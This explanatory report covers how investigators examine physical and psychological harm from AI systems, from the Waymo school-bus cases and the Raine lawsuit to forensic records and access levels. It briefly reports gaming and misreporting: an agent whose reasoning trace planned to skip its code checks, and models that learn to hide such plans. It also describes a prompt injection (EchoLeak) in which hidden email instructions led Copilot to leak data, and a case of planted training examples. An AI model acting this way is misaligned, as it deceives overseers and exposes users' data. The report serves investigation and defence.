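# Investigating physical and psychological harm from AI: what investigators need access to

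## AI incidents, the harm they do and who investigates them

An AI incident investigation examines an event in which an AI system may have done harm. The event may be a death, an injury, a mental health crisis, a loss of money, or a damaging action by a software agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser). Investigators have to find out what happened, whether the system contributed and why. Companies hold most of the evidence, so what investigators can learn depends a good deal on what the company recorded and will hand over.

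On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a driverless car run by Waymo stopped for a school bus that was loading children, then drove past it while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that, before moving off, the car had sent a remote worker a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals, and that the worker had answered no.

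Nine months earlier a 16-year-old Californian, Adam Raine, died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI. They allege that he began using the chatbot for help with schoolwork in September 2024 and grew dependent on it (Tech Policy Press, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). They also allege that it validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide*, 2025).

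In both cases, an investigator asks what happened, who was harmed and how badly, what contributed, and whether it could happen again. Most of the answers came quickly in Austin, where cameras on the bus filmed the car and nobody was harmed. It clearly could happen again, since Texas officials had already counted at least 19 such passings that school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). It is still unclear how much the software and the worker's wrong answer each contributed. In the Raine case, the death is undisputed and the chat logs may preserve nearly every word, but the logs alone cannot show whether the conversations changed what he did. Investigators also have reason to ask whether it could happen again, as OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits by December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese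 Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

### Incidents and near misses

Much of the field uses a definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and certain legal rights, or to property, communities or the environment. The definition includes misuse and use for purposes the maker never intended. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health.

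A near miss is an event that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not. Perset and Aranda class near misses as AI hazards, a broader category that also includes risks that have not yet led to any event, such as a flaw in a system's design or training. Under their definition, the Austin passing is a hazard, not an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public non-profit collection, includes "near harm" in its definition of an incident, so the same passing qualifies as one there. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that current definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident, and so do the laws that require companies to report.

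Whether incident records include near misses or only harm affects what anyone can learn, and when. By January 2026 the Austin school district had counted about two dozen cases involving Waymo cars and school buses, none of which involved a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Counted as near misses, these cases point to a repeating fault that engineers can trace before a car hits a child. That same month a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and the student reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB. The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a file on the crash, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which lists one crash, one injury and no deaths. A record limited to harm would omit the Austin cases and start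 with the Santa Monica crash, which may have had quite a different cause.

Older high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats near-miss reporting as one of the choices that designers of any new system must make.

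Near misses are easier to recognise on a road, where a school bus's stop arm is either out or not, than in a conversation. If someone talks to a chatbot about suicide and comes to no harm, the exchange may have been a near miss or it may have helped, and an outsider who reads the log often can't tell which. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reserves "near-miss" for cases where harm was imminent and uses "harm issue" for those where there was only a reasonable probability of harm.

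Neither kind of count measures how common a harm is. The AI Incident Database had indexed more than 1,200 incidents and near misses by October 2025, but it relies on journalism and so over-represents incidents that attract attention (Hoffmann, 2025, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*). By the database's own account, clusters in its listings also partly reflect what its editors happened to be researching (AI Incident Database, 2026).

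### Kinds of harm, and the link to the system

Physical harm is injury or death. Psychological harm is harm to mental health, which the OECD wording treats like any other harm to health. Financial harm is lost money, and property harm is damage to things people own, including computers. The OECD puts financial loss under property, but investigators will usually want to separate the two because the evidence differs. Software agents can quite easily cause property harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an agent with remote access to its user's computer that changed the system until the computer no longer worked.

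Hoffmann and Frase also distinguish between tangible and intangible harm. Tangible harm is material, so a third party can observe it and verify it later, such as a broken arm, a damaged car or lost income. Intangible harm generally can't be observed or verified directly, though its consequences may be visible. In their example, a child watches a violent video. An onlooker might see tears, but the harm could occur without them, and months later nobody could confirm it the way a doctor can confirm a fracture. One kind of harm can lead to the other, as when someone has to pay for treatment for psychological harm.

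The Raine case involves both tangible harm, Raine's death, and intangible harm, the psychological decline his parents describe. An investigator has to piece together that decline from messages, witness accounts and medical records, which reasonable people may interpret differently.

Definitions of AI harm differ in how closely the harm must be linked to the system. Hoffmann and Frase's CSET test requires a clear chain of events and a harm that would not have occurred without the system's behaviour, while the OECD wording accepts an indirect contribution. The difference matters a great deal for chatbot cases, because under the CSET test an investigator has to say whether a death would have happened without the chatbot, which is a question about events that never took place. The OECD test lets the investigator record a contribution without answering that question.

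For reports of incidents, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, offer a menu of links, and more than one can apply:

- the system was the direct cause;
- it was a contributing factor;
- it failed to act on something it should have caught;
- someone relied on it too much, or misused it on purpose;
- a developer, operator or user made a mistake;
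- the system worked as intended but broke the law.

The remote worker's answer in Austin looks like an operator's mistake, but the car also failed to recognise the signals. The Raines' case rests partly on an alleged failure to act. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported their allegation that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations, and that it used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material but not to stop conversations about self-harm. Harm can also occur without a malfunction. One of the six routes to harm that Hoffmann found in incident records is "integration harm", an unintended result of using a system in a particular setting.

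### The parts of an AI system

Following one message through a chatbot shows where a fault might lie. The model turns input into output. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which stay the same across conversations until the developer changes the model. Users always reach the model through ordinary software called the scaffold, which assembles the input: the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer or deployer), then anything the product has kept in memory from the user's earlier conversations, then the user's own words.

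Before answering, many models write a reasoning trace, a text in which they work towards the reply. Some also call tools, such as a browser, a programming environment or a bank account, and the scaffold feeds the results back to the model. The scaffold may also filter the reply before the user sees it. The activity log is a time-stamped record of the system's inputs, outputs and actions, to the extent that the company keeps one. A driverless car is built in a broadly similar way, but it takes input from cameras and other sensors instead of typed words, and it steers and brakes instead of replying.

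Faults in different parts can look alike from outside. Ezell and colleagues collect examples:

- **Training.** In April 2025 an OpenAI update made the model GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined badly.
- **System prompt.** In May 2025 someone altered the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and it began to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.
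- **Scaffold.** A coding agent may fail to fix a bug because the software around it never passes on all the error messages.

In any of these cases, a user sees only that the system behaves badly. An investigator who cannot see the system prompt may well blame the model for behavior caused by an instruction that someone added to the prompt the day before.

A reasoning trace is sometimes useful evidence because it can appear to show what a model intended. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's trace contained its plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. The same research found that training that penalises such thoughts can teach a model to hide the behaviour. A trace may also fail to reflect what drove the answer, so a harmless-looking trace does not prove that no one was at fault.

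Different organisations may hold these parts. OpenAI develops and deploys ChatGPT, but in Hoffmann's example, an insurance company offers its customers a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. OpenAI is then the developer, the insurance company is the deployer and the customers are the users. The insurance company might hold the conversations but never have had the weights.

### Who investigates, and what each must establish

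Several investigators often examine one event, and they want different things from it.

| Investigator | What it must establish | How sure it must be |
|---|---|---|
| Safety board | The probable cause, and what would prevent a repeat | The board's own judgement of the evidence |
| Regulator or attorney general | Whether a company broke the law or sold an unsafe product | Little to open an inquiry; usually "more likely than not" to win a civil case |
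| Police and prosecutors | Whether someone committed a crime, and who | Beyond reasonable doubt to convict |
| Coroner or medical examiner | Who died, when and where, the medical cause, and whether it was an accident, suicide or something else | Varies by country; "more likely than not" in England and Wales |
| Court expert | The technical or medical facts on which liability turns | An opinion firm enough to help a court decide what is more likely than not |
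| Insurer | Whether the policy covers the loss, and how much to pay | Enough to settle; the civil standard if the dispute goes to court |
| The developer's own team | What went wrong and what to change | Whatever the company thinks is enough to act on |
| Outside researchers | Whether the system tends to behave this way | Results that others can reproduce |

The standard of proof depends on an investigation's purpose, because the purpose determines the consequences of a mistake. A wrongful conviction can take away someone's liberty, so criminal courts require near certainty. A civil judgment mostly transfers money between two parties, so the balance of probabilities is enough. A needless safety recommendation wastes some engineering time, while a late one may lead to a death, so a safety board can reasonably recommend a fix for a factor that only probably contributed to the harm.

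NHTSA opened its evaluation of Waymo cars passing school buses in October 2025, and less than eight weeks later Waymo announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars. The NTSB, whose job is to explain what happened, works far more slowly. The vehicle-safety researcher Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects its final report to take 12 to 24 months. But the quick recall did not end the problem. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in January, after the recall, and the NTSB has since added another incident, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

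A finding made for one purpose often can't be used for another. US law keeps the NTSB's conclusions on probable cause out of lawsuits for damages, so an injured person who sues needs their own experts. A coroner can record a suicide without deciding what part a chatbot played, and in England and Wales may not rule on any named person's liability. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* claims defective design, failure to warn and negligence, and for each claim they will have to connect OpenAI's conduct to their son's death. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases, described in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Public enforcers such as these can often prove a breach, such as a deceptive claim about safety, without proving that it caused a particular person's death.

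Developers can act on much less evidence than a court would need. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days and went back to the previous version, with little more than a hypothesis about what had caused the flattery. That would not have been enough to show a court what the update had done to any one user.

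## How investigating an AI system differs from investigating an ordinary product

Investigators of ordinary products usually secure the failed item, examine it with the other parties present, test an identical unit, compare the item with its specification, look for similar failures and then identify a defect. This routine works best when the item stays the same after the accident and someone other than the maker can take possession of it, but most AI systems meet neither condition.

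### The routine, with an overheating fridge-freezer

The Grenfell Tower fire in London started in the kitchen of a fourth-floor flat on 14 June 2017, and police identified a Hotpoint fridge-freezer as involved. The building's cladding was the main reason the fire spread so fast, but the investigation of the appliance is a well-documented example of how investigators usually examine an ordinary product, and of what can go wrong.

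Investigators begin by trying to keep the item as the accident left it. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Examining and Preparing Items* (2022), a standard for evidence that may end up in court, requires them to describe and photograph the item before any test. They must also record every transfer from one person or storage place to another. The other side can use a gap in this record, called the chain of custody, to challenge the evidence. Conditions at Grenfell made it very hard to preserve evidence this way. As the appliance's maker, Whirlpool, pointed out in its closing submissions to the public inquiry, a fire officer accepted that nobody had checked the water from the flat for debris before it went down the lift shaft. A short piece of wire that later became central to the case came from a bag of debris that investigators collected in a bedroom 27 days after the fire.

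Some tests, such as cutting open a connector, permanently alter the evidence, so nobody else can examine it in its original state. Under the ASTM standard, examiners therefore do nondestructive tests first, and before a destructive one they recommend that the other interested parties have a chance to take part or watch. At a joint inspection, experts may examine parts under a microscope, take electrical readings, lay the remains out roughly where they were at the time of the incident, and compare them with an undamaged unit of the same model (Jensen Hughes' *Joint Inspections of Forensic Evidence*).

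An undamaged unit is useful only if it has the same design as the damaged one. The inquiry's electrical expert, Glover, relied heavily on a second fridge-freezer of the same model, and Whirlpool objected that it had a different compressor and different wiring. One wire ran for 17 centimetres inside the compressor's compartment in the test unit but only 7 centimetres in the burnt one. Whirlpool argued that the damage Glover placed inside the compartment must therefore have been outside it. Whirlpool had an obvious interest in the answer, but its point that one model number covered two designs is fair.

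Investigators can check claims about a product against its specification. Glover estimated that 5 to 10 amps flowed through the connector he blamed. Whirlpool replied that the data plate on units with the same compressor listed 0.5 amps, and that the real current was probably 0.3 to 0.4. Heat rises with the square of the current, so through a resistance of one ohm, 5 amps produces 25 watts and 0.4 amps produces 0.16, which Whirlpool said was too little to overheat the connector.

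Investigators next ask whether other units have failed or might. Government experts examined the burnt appliance, had other units of the model tested and analysed the documents. They concluded in May 2018 that the model met legal safety requirements, that the risk was low and that no recall was necessary (UK government's *Independent investigation finds no further action required on fridge freezer model*). Officials had to advise owners before that result was available. According to Hansard (2018), the record of the UK Parliament, they told owners within days to keep using the appliance, because they judged that advising people to stop would pose a greater risk to public health.

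Public reports help with this step. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) learns of incidents through a hotline and a public website, and from hospitals, police, medical examiners and companies (CPSC's *FAQs For Consumers*). Consumer Reports searched that website and found at least 386 reports of oven glass shattering unexpectedly across five brands between January 2025 and March 2026.

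The last step is to name a defect. Which?'s *Wiring in Hotpoint fridge freezer blamed for Grenfell Tower fire* (2018) reports that Glover settled on a poor crimp, a connection that gripped the wires too loosely and overheated. But two laboratories had already examined the piece of wire central to his theory and found no sign of the electrical damage he saw there. Whirlpool also objected that Glover had been instructed to assume an electrical cause, so his findings could hardly count as evidence for one. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 1 report volume 1* found that an electrical fault in the fridge-freezer had started the fire, but could not establish precisely what the fault was.

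Some product investigations trace the hazard to a specific component. From the early 1990s, the CPSC recalled more than a million coffeemakers because of one kind of part, a thermal cut-off that should have stopped them overheating (CPSC (2018)). Other investigations identify only the appliance, so an AI investigation that does not find a precise fault has not necessarily done worse.

### Where the routine breaks down

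| Step | With an appliance | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the item | Seal it and store it | The company can change the system remotely, or withdraw it |
| Examine it with all parties present | Each side's experts watch the tests | The company holds the model and most of the records |
| Test an identical unit | Find another of the same model | Identical inputs can give different outputs, and behaviour may depend on one user's history |
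| Compare it with its specification | Measure it against ratings and safety standards | There is seldom a specification precise enough to fail |
| Look for similar failures | Search reports by make and model | Harmful conversations differ in wording, and companies hold most of them privately |
| Name a defect | Point to a part | Several firms may supply the parts, and harm can build up over months of conversation |

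*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses an invented case to show how much the first two rows matter. A financial firm deploys an assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks, the assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have planted bad examples in the training data, corrupted a document the assistant looks up, or hidden instructions in text it reads. A model update or a weak check on transactions could also explain this behaviour.

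In this story, the model's developer can examine the training data and traces the behaviour to planted examples with high confidence. The financial firm can't see the training data, but it can show that the suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that its transaction checks ran as configured, which supports a conclusion of medium confidence. A regulator with only the outputs can show that the assistant misbehaves systematically, but not whether the model or its inputs are the cause, and by then the developer has updated the model. If the product were a fridge-freezer kept in sealed storage, all three could have examined the same physical evidence.

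Testing an identical unit can also miss a failure that depends on the system's surroundings. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that looks up each customer's past orders before giving advice. When the order system receives too many requests, it rejects some of them, and the agent gives generic advice. An investigator who tests the agent at a quiet time will probably see it work normally. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations poses a similar problem, because a new account lacks the history that shaped the replies in question.

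The missing specification is mostly a problem for general-purpose systems. A driverless car has to obey traffic law, so the Austin investigators could say that the car should have stayed behind the school bus. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent whose system prompt assigns it the role of a car salesman. If a customer asks it to research something unrelated and it agrees, an investigator can't tell from the prompt whether it has malfunctioned. Some developers publish guidelines on how their models should behave, and an investigator should read them, but a principle such as being helpful without causing harm leaves far more room for argument than a limit of 0.5 amps.

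A defect is hardest to name when the harm came through conversation. An investigator can point to an overheated connector, but in the Raine case the parents allege harm from months of messages, and there may be no single reply at which the system failed. The investigator may have to treat the pattern of messages as the defect, and then say at what point an ordinary product would have behaved differently. Investigators can also make the mistake Whirlpool complained of, because anyone told to find which part of a chatbot failed has already assumed that a part did. Dehghantanha and Homayoun sensibly consider throughout that the model may have worked as built, with no attack, and still produced something harmful.

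### What aviation, medicine and computer forensics offer

Wreckage rarely shows what a pilot or driver did, so transport investigators depend on recorders installed beforehand. The NTSB completed work on 529 recorders and other electronic devices in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Its engineers also synchronise voice, data and video recordings to a single timeline. Someone investigating an AI system needs to do the same with chat logs, records of an agent's actions and data from the user's phone.

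Without a recording, investigators may never be able to explain an accident. In October 2024 a streetcar in Somerville, Massachusetts, passed a double-red signal at 26 mph over the speed limit and derailed. It had no cameras recording the driver or the track, and the NTSB could not determine why the driver had failed to operate it safely. The transit authority began fitting cameras to all its streetcars the following April. AI companies can decide what their systems will log before an accident happens. Even with logs, though, an AI investigator usually has to accept whatever the company exports, whereas the NTSB extracts the data from a recorder in its own laboratory.

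Investigators in aviation and related fields also have a good way of handling accidents with several causes. In March 2023, a gas explosion at a chocolate factory in West Reading, Pennsylvania, killed seven people. Gas had leaked from an old plastic fitting that had degraded in the heat from a cracked steam pipe. The gas company did not know the steam pipe was there, and the factory did not know the pipe had corroded. The NTSB named the degraded fitting as the probable cause and listed the other failures as contributing to it. A report on an AI incident could similarly separate the developer's part from the deployer's.

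Ezell and colleagues adapt a method from aviation that traces an accident from the immediate mistake back to the organisation's practices. They look for errors in how an agent understood or carried out its task, conditions in its surroundings, and weaknesses in its design. Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The page is a condition in the surroundings, and poor filtering of the agent's input is a weakness in the design. Addressing either could prevent a repeat, so the investigator doesn't have to pick one true cause.

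Medicine has the most experience with harms that also occur without the product. People who have never taken a particular drug also become depressed or have heart attacks, and a drug's harm may take months to appear. Drug regulators therefore accept reports of suspected reactions without asking for proof that the drug caused them. They look for reactions reported more often than expected with one drug, then use studies to find out whether the drug is responsible. As with counts of AI incidents, the number of reports does not show how common the harm is.

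This approach suits chatbots well, provided that reports give the model version, the amount of use and when it took place, which correspond to a drug's name, dose and dates. Doctors who assess a single case ask whether the symptoms began after the patient started the drug, eased when the patient stopped it and returned when the patient restarted it. An investigator can also ask about the timing of chatbot use, but could not ethically restart it to see whether a suicidal crisis returned. The comparison is also limited because two people who each spend a hundred hours with a chatbot may read completely different text, while two tablets from one batch contain the same compound.

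Investigators can use techniques from computer forensics almost unchanged on saved conversations, training data and model weights. When examiners receive a file, they compute a hash, a short string of characters that will almost certainly differ if anyone alters the file later. They then store the original where nobody can change it and log each transfer. Examiners also collect evidence in the order it would disappear, starting with the contents of memory on an ordinary computer. For AI, Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose starting with the temporary contents of the chips that run the model, then collecting logs, and then the weights and training data.

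In their ordering, the evidence that disappears fastest survives only if the company was already recording it, and the evidence that lasts longest, which often best explains the cause, usually stays with the developer. The people who first notice the harm tend to have neither kind of evidence. Conventional forensics also lacks a way to tie an old output to the exact system that produced it, because examiners working from a disk never needed one. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for model version attestation, a verifiable, dated link between the behaviour and the model and settings that produced it. They acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated their overall method on a body of real investigations.

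### Differences of degree and of kind

Most of the rows in the table also describe products that people have used for years, so AI doesn't necessarily need an entirely new kind of investigation. Makers of connected cars update them remotely and hold much of the driving data. Online services change without notice, show each user something different based on past behaviour, and keep the logs on their own servers. An investigator trying to find out what a social network showed a teenager last spring already faces most of the same obstacles. Makers of medical devices commonly examine their own products after a failure, so evidence held by the maker isn't new either.

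Ordinary machines are not always easy to fix either, even once investigators have identified a likely cause. After a railcar fire near Philadelphia in February 2025, which preliminary findings attributed to an electrical defect, the same fleet had four more fires, two of them after the operator's first attempts to reduce the risk. Similarly, a Waymo vehicle made another illegal pass a few weeks after the company's software recall.

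These are differences of degree, and companies could make them much smaller. Even the variation between runs depends partly on things a company can save, including the model version, its settings, the random numbers it used and the documents it looked up. In one respect, AI is easier to investigate than a fridge-freezer, because a company that has kept the weights can run an exact copy of the model thousands of times without wearing it out. Fire damages a fridge-freezer, and each destructive test uses up more of what is left.

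The better argument for a difference in kind is that an AI system's behavior is harder to explain. When ordinary software goes wrong, an investigator with the code can usually find the instruction responsible, because a programmer wrote it. Nobody wrote a model's weights line by line. OpenAI had complete access to GPT-4o and could still only suspect which combination of changes had made it so flattering. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that even techniques that require full access, such as tracing an output back to training examples, can indicate a cause but don't automatically prove it, and that the results are hard for others to reproduce.

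Better records will not remove that difficulty. In this respect an AI system is closer to a driver than to a fridge-freezer, which is partly why Ezell and colleagues draw on research into human error. Cameras in the Somerville streetcar would have shown what the driver was doing on the approach to the signal, but investigators might still have had to infer why.

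## The records and technical access an investigator needs

An AI incident usually has several possible explanations at first, and a record is worth requesting if it would rule some of them out. Ezell and colleagues built their framework for incidents involving software agents around this idea. They sort possible causes into three groups and list the records that would test for each. Most of the framework also applies to chatbots.

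### Causes and the records that test for them

System factors are faults in the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next, including the training data, the feedback and methods the developer used to shape the model, the system prompt and the scaffold. Every user gets the same system, so one fault can cause a class of incidents. For instance, if people rate agreeable answers above correct ones, training on those ratings can teach a model to flatter everyone.

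Contextual factors are the conditions of a particular use. The user's request may be vague or conflict with the system prompt. A tool may be unavailable, or may give the agent more power than the task needs. The information the agent reads may be false, or an attacker may have planted instructions in it.

Cognitive errors are mistakes an agent makes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting while it carries out a task. Ezell and colleagues describe a coding assistant that has to add payments to a website. It may overlook existing code and plan a duplicate, or fail to understand that a subscription means charging the customer repeatedly. It may write its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one exists, or leave out the code that handles errors. They use "cognitive" only for flaws that show in what an agent writes or does, though the word suggests a human mind.

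The system, the context and a cognitive error often all contribute to one incident. The cognitive error comes just before the harm, and the system and context make it more likely. An investigator who reports that an agent "misunderstood the request" therefore still has to explain why the misunderstanding happened.

The records that test for these causes are activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Some of them belong in the first report of an incident, while the company should keep others in case an investigator asks. Arranged by question, the recommendations look roughly like this:

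| Question | Records that help answer it | In the first report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the user's request clear? | The user's messages | Redacted extracts | Full text, with times and session identifiers |
| Did something the agent read mislead it? | Web pages, emails and tool results that entered the model | Parts that reveal nothing private | Complete inputs |
| Did standing instructions cause the behaviour? | The system prompt | Any published documentation | The exact prompt in force |
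| Did the software around the model fail? | Inputs and outputs of each part of the scaffold | Extracts that reveal nothing private | Full logs, and the code if necessary |
| Did a recent change introduce the fault? | Version numbers and change logs | The exact model and system version | What changed, including training data and methods |
| Did a tool fail, or have too much power? | The tool's version, permissions, errors and state | What the tool is and what it can do | Every call, its result, and the tool's state before and after |
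| Where did the agent go wrong? | Reasoning traces, replies and actions | Redacted extracts | Complete traces and outputs |
| Does it happen again under the same conditions? | Settings, random seeds and access to the same version | Settings that are not sensitive | A working copy of the system as it was |

Most of these records are useful for testing only one of the three kinds of cause. Reasoning traces, the system's replies and actions, and the times and identifiers attached to them are useful for all three, so an investigator who can get only a few records should probably ask for these. Reasoning traces can be misleading, however.

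Investigators need tool records, which are easy to forget. If a shopping agent buys the wrong item, its log may show that it clicked "buy", but investigators can tell whether the agent chose the item or it was already in the cart only if they have the cart's contents from before the click. Users have some of this information, such as which accounts they let the agent use and how they had set up their browser.

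### First reports and records kept on request

Anyone may report an incident, including a user with just screenshots, so a first report can't require records that only the company has. The report may also reach many readers, and full logs contain private messages and details of the company's design. Ezell and colleagues therefore want companies to include redacted logs and basic facts in the first report and keep complete records for investigators.

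The first report should always include the exact model version and settings, because investigators can't reconstruct the event without them and they contain little personal information. A user may be unable to find out which version they used, so the company may have to add this information to the user's report.

It is harder to settle how long a company should keep complete logs. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that the company extends if someone begins an investigation or if the agent does risky work such as making purchases. They cite Anthropic's practice in 2025 of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its rules. Thirty days may be enough when an agent deletes a file, since the owner will usually notice. It is far too short for harm that builds up over months of conversation, where the early messages may matter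 most. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, so an investigator has only what the customer kept.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun define levels of access by what investigators can obtain, whoever they work for:

- **Black-box access** covers inputs, outputs and whatever else an outsider can observe, such as timing. Investigators can test the system's behaviour and gather statistics on its answers. They can also train a surrogate, a stand-in model that imitates the original, and study that.
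- **Grey-box access** adds logs, prompts, records of tool calls, the documents the system looks up and its configuration. Investigators can follow a hidden instruction from the document that contained it into the model's input, and replay recorded inputs through the parts they can reach.
- **White-box access** adds the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer trained the model. Investigators can look for the training examples behind a behaviour, compare the weights with an earlier version that worked, and examine activations, the numbers a model computes on the way from input to output.

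A company that deploys someone else's model typically has grey-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun think this is the most common kind of access in practice, and that people who have it are most often the first to notice an incident. They also warn that real access is incomplete. An investigator may have the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the system prompt.

Definitions of these terms vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines white-box access as access to a model's weights, activations and architecture. It classes access to training data, source code, logs and internal documents separately, as "outside-the-box" access. Under these definitions, a company could keep a promise of white-box access without handing over any training records, so it is safer for investigators to ask for each record by name.

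### One incident at three levels of access

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case of the assistant that promoted a fraudulent product, the financial firm, the model's provider and the regulator reached different conclusions because they had different levels of access. The assistant combines another company's model with a system prompt, a store of documents, the customers' histories and a tool that makes transactions. Automatic checks are supposed to block improper transactions.

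The financial firm can collect everything except the model and its training records. It freezes the document store, exports its logs, and arranges the prompts, documents, tool calls and checks in the order they occurred. It can then rule out the suspect document as the sole cause and confirm that the checks ran as configured.

Despite these findings, the document could still have contributed in combination with something in the model. Even if the checks ran as configured, they may have been too loose, and a stricter check might have blocked the transaction whatever the model did. The firm can tighten its checks before anyone knows why the assistant favoured the fraudulent product.

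The model's provider can also examine the weights and the fine-tuning data, which is the set of extra examples it used to adapt a general model to this kind of work. It finds the planted examples in that data. It could test whether a model update caused the harm by comparing the weights before and after.

The regulator starts with reported outputs and whatever the firm chooses to provide. It can save transcripts and the version label the system reported, and it uses a surrogate to show a pattern of harmful advice. It can't identify the cause from the pattern, because either planted examples or a corrupted document could produce the same advice. The pattern might still be enough evidence for the regulator to demand more records or warn customers.

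In the story, the firm then files a report that combines its own reconstruction with the provider's finding and states its confidence in each claim separately. This works because the provider cooperates and reports evidence against itself. In a real dispute, the provider would have good reason to blame the corrupted document or the firm's checks, and neither the firm nor the regulator could test that claim without white-box access. A finding from the provider alone should therefore carry less weight when it clears the provider.

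### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work email. In 2025, security researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could lead Copilot to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak to test how much an investigator could learn from public information.

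They could identify a factor in each of their three groups. The scaffold neither caught the malicious input nor stopped confidential information from going to an outsider. The contextual factor was that the attacker's message sat in an inbox Copilot could read. The cognitive error is less clear. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for a trusted user's request, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

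An investigator would want to know which, because the remedies differ. If the model failed to distinguish the commands from a request, Microsoft could mark outside text more clearly as material to read, not obey. If the model did distinguish them, clearer marking would probably achieve little, and Microsoft would have to change how the model responds to such commands or rely on blocking the output.

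Three sets of records would help an investigator, and none of them is public. Detailed activity logs would contain the email as it entered the system, the prompts the scaffold built from it and everything Copilot produced. Reasoning traces might show how the model prioritised the hidden commands relative to the user's wishes. Documentation of Microsoft's defences and a log of changes to them would help show whether the fix stops this kind of attack or only the researchers' example. An investigator with access to the versions of Copilot from before and after the fix could also test variations of the email on both.

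Public information therefore showed that the flaw existed, roughly how an attacker could use it, and that Microsoft had acted. That is enough for a company deciding whether to install the fix, but not for anyone who has to judge whether Microsoft's design was careless or how much risk remains.

### What agents require

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) adds to the list of records for agents. It draws on 23 experts to work out what a report on an attack against an agent should contain. Much of that information is about who was acting, and with whose permission, each time the agent used a tool.

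Suppose an agent deletes a shared folder. If it was signed in as its user, the file server's log will probably list the deletion under the user's name, even though the user may have known nothing about it. If it had its own account, the investigator needs to find out who gave that account permission to delete. The agent may also have been working for another agent that passed on a person's request inaccurately. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the identity and permissions behind each tool call and the full chain of delegation back to the person or agent that started it.

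Pustozerova and colleagues also distinguish between what an agent was able to do and what it did. A company's documents may state that a person approves every important step, even though the user let the agent run unattended. The log should therefore record how much freedom the agent had at the time and which of the available tools it used. It should also record what the agent read from its memory and wrote to it, because an attacker can plant something there well before it causes harm. Investigators must be able to interpret the entries, so "clicked on the approve button" is much more useful than "clicked on this part of the page".

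Some of these records may be on the user's computer. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on a user's machine and acts through messaging apps, a browser and files. They copied the disk after each action in a series and compared the copies to see what each action had left behind. Session transcripts were the richest source because they include the conversation, reasoning traces and tool calls. The disk also held the agent's permissions, older copies of its settings, its credentials, its notes on the user, and records of scheduled tasks and of work it had delegated.

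Someone who has the computer can learn, without asking a company, whether the agent acted on a request or on a schedule, and whether anyone had widened its permissions beforehand. But the model's provider still holds the weights and its own logs. Gruber and Hilgert add that the same input can leave different traces, because the model partly determines which tools are used. If an investigator repeats a request on a clean machine and finds different files, that does not show that anyone tampered with the originals.

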